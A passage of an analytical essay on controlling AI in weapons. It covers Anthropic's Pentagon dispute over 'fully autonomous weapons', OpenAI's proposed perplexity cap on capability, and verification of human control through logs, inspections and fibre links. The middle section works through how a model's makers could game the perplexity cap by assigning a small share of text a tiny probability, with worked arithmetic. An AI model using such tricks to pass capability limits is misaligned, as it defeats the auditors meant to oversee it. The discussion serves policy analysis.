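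Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He accepted the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine and thought fully autonomous ones might one day be necessary for national defence, but said current models were not reliable enough to power them. The company's limit therefore depended on how reliable models were at the time, and could lapse as they improved.

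Missile defence caused trouble here too. The *Washington Post* reported that Pentagon officials had asked whether Claude could help stop a nuclear missile heading for the United States. A defence official said Amodei had told them to call Anthropic and work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had already agreed to allow missile defence. If it had, it made an exception to its own line before anyone applied that line to a particular weapon.

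Bloomberg reported in March that Anthropic had also entered a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Claude would have turned a commander's orders into instructions for the drones but would not have chosen targets. That distinction is real but narrow, because if the commander says "clear that ridge", a program that assigns each drone a slope to search has some influence over whom the drones find.

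The two sides in the dispute nominally agreed about fully autonomous weapons, since the Pentagon said it did not want AI weapons that operated without human involvement. They disagreed about whether a supplier could write the restriction into a contract and have a say in what it meant. Neither side publicly named a weapon that one would allow and the other would forbid, so the dispute did not really test whether anyone could apply the phrase "fully autonomous weapons".

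A company is in some ways better placed than an enemy to notice a breach, since it knows its own model and may be able to monitor how customers use it. It sees much less on classified military networks. It would also have trouble with indirect uses, such as an engineer asking Claude to improve the code of a drone that later flies without it. The limit also binds only one supplier. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the rupture, and neither company's terms restrain Russian or Chinese forces, so reciprocity can't sustain the limit in a war.

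### A numerical cap on capability

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a way to preserve humanity's control over its own future, not as a weapons rule. The proposal is still a useful comparison because it uses a number instead of a disputed word like "autonomous".

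The suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model gives a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If p is always 1/4, perplexity is 4, as if the model were guessing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be set as a minimum perplexity. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies should not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a certain milestone.

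Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, point out how a company could cheat. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), they imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, although it may be very capable. A quieter version would also work. Suppose the limit forbids scores below 5 and a model scores 4. If its makers alter it so that one piece of text in fifty gets a probability of only one in a million, its average becomes

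0.98 × ln 4 + 0.02 × ln 1,000,000 ≈ 1.63,

and its perplexity rises to e^1.63 ≈ 5.1. The model now complies, though it may do most tasks as well as before. Auditors who could read the training code and data would probably catch the crude versions. Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap, because it would set a baseline that companies could improve, but they say it would need a reasonable third party to judge compliance. The OpenAI proposal names no such party, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out, and it does not say where the first limit should be.

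Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He calls the measure an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but he objects to basing a limit on it. He says it is easy to game and misses the skills that models gain in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards them for succeeding at tasks. He argues that a cap would push companies to put more effort into that stage, which has its own alignment problems.

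The evidence supports Kaplan on what the measure misses. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that scored about the same at predicting text but 127 and 149 on an index of capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) finds little difference in the measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A cap set just beyond GPT-4's score could have allowed most of the progress between them.

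Even a perfect cap would do little about autonomous weapons. The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia carried a small civilian computer, and a program can recognise propane tanks without predicting text. There is also no natural place to set the cap, so companies would be under pressure to move it whenever a rival seemed close.

### Could a human decision leave a trace?

All the limits above depend on whether a person made a decision, and a decision leaves no physical evidence such as a crater or residue. Engineers could try to create a record of it.

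In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed using logs to verify human control of weapons. For each attack, an army would record what the operator saw, what the operator ordered and when. It would then calculate a digital fingerprint of that record and send only the fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the attack, to an international body. If another state later complained about a strike, investigators could ask for the record and check that it still matched the fingerprint.

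Such logs could expose approval in name only. An officer who logged 1,000 approvals in an eight-hour shift would have had, on average, less than 29 seconds for each. But the fingerprint proves only that nobody changed the record after sending it. The army could have recorded a fictitious operator or had a program press the button. It could also keep some drones out of the system, and investigators would then have to show that an unrecorded strike came from a drone that chose its own target and not from a shell. Logs may be most useful inside armies that already want to follow the rule.

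Inspectors could examine the weapons themselves, checking a drone's software and trying it on test targets, much as missile inspectors measured canisters at Votkinsk. But a soldier could load new software within minutes of the inspectors leaving, while the missiles stayed the same size. Secrecy is another obstacle because, as Scharre and Lamberth observe, the transparency that would reassure a rival may also reveal weaknesses. An inspector who learns how a drone recognises tanks also learns how to disguise a tank from it. Few governments would allow such inspections in peacetime, and probably none would during a war.

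States could require every attack drone to have a fibre or radio link, and treat one without either as a breach. This rule would rely on visible hardware, which does not show whether a person was in control. Since 2024 Russia and Ukraine have both flown large numbers of drones that trail a thin optical fibre, through which a pilot steers without a radio signal that the enemy could jam. The fibre is easy to find afterwards and is good evidence that the drone had a connection. The missing antenna was part of the evidence at Zaporizhzhia. But a computer can send commands through a fibre as easily as a pilot can, and a drone can carry a radio and ignore it. The rule would catch armies that left out the link to save money or weight, and they could soon add one.

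A ban on powerful onboard computers would target autonomy more directly, but it would also stop drones from finishing attacks after jamming, which many armies regard as essential. The necessary chips are cheap, small and common in civilian products, and inspectors would have to open the drones to find them.

Nuclear forces come nearest to a physical solution. In American underground launch centres, two officers have to turn keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A visitor could verify this by looking. But the officers are carrying out an order, and inspecting the keys wouldn't show whether the president gave it after careful thought or because a program had presented a false alarm as a certainty.

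| Proposal | Simple | Visible to an enemy | All-or-nothing | Natural stopping place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use | Yes | No | Yes | At the launch decision, but not in the warning before it |
| No autonomous weapons against people | Mostly | Sometimes, in wreckage | For people as targets | Partly, between people and objects |
| No autonomous weapons at all | In wording only | Rarely | Yes, until it exempts missile defence | No, since autonomy comes in degrees |
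| Company limits on "fully autonomous weapons" | In wording only | No | No, it covers one supplier | No |
| Cap on perplexity (not a weapons rule) | A single number | Only through auditors | No | No |
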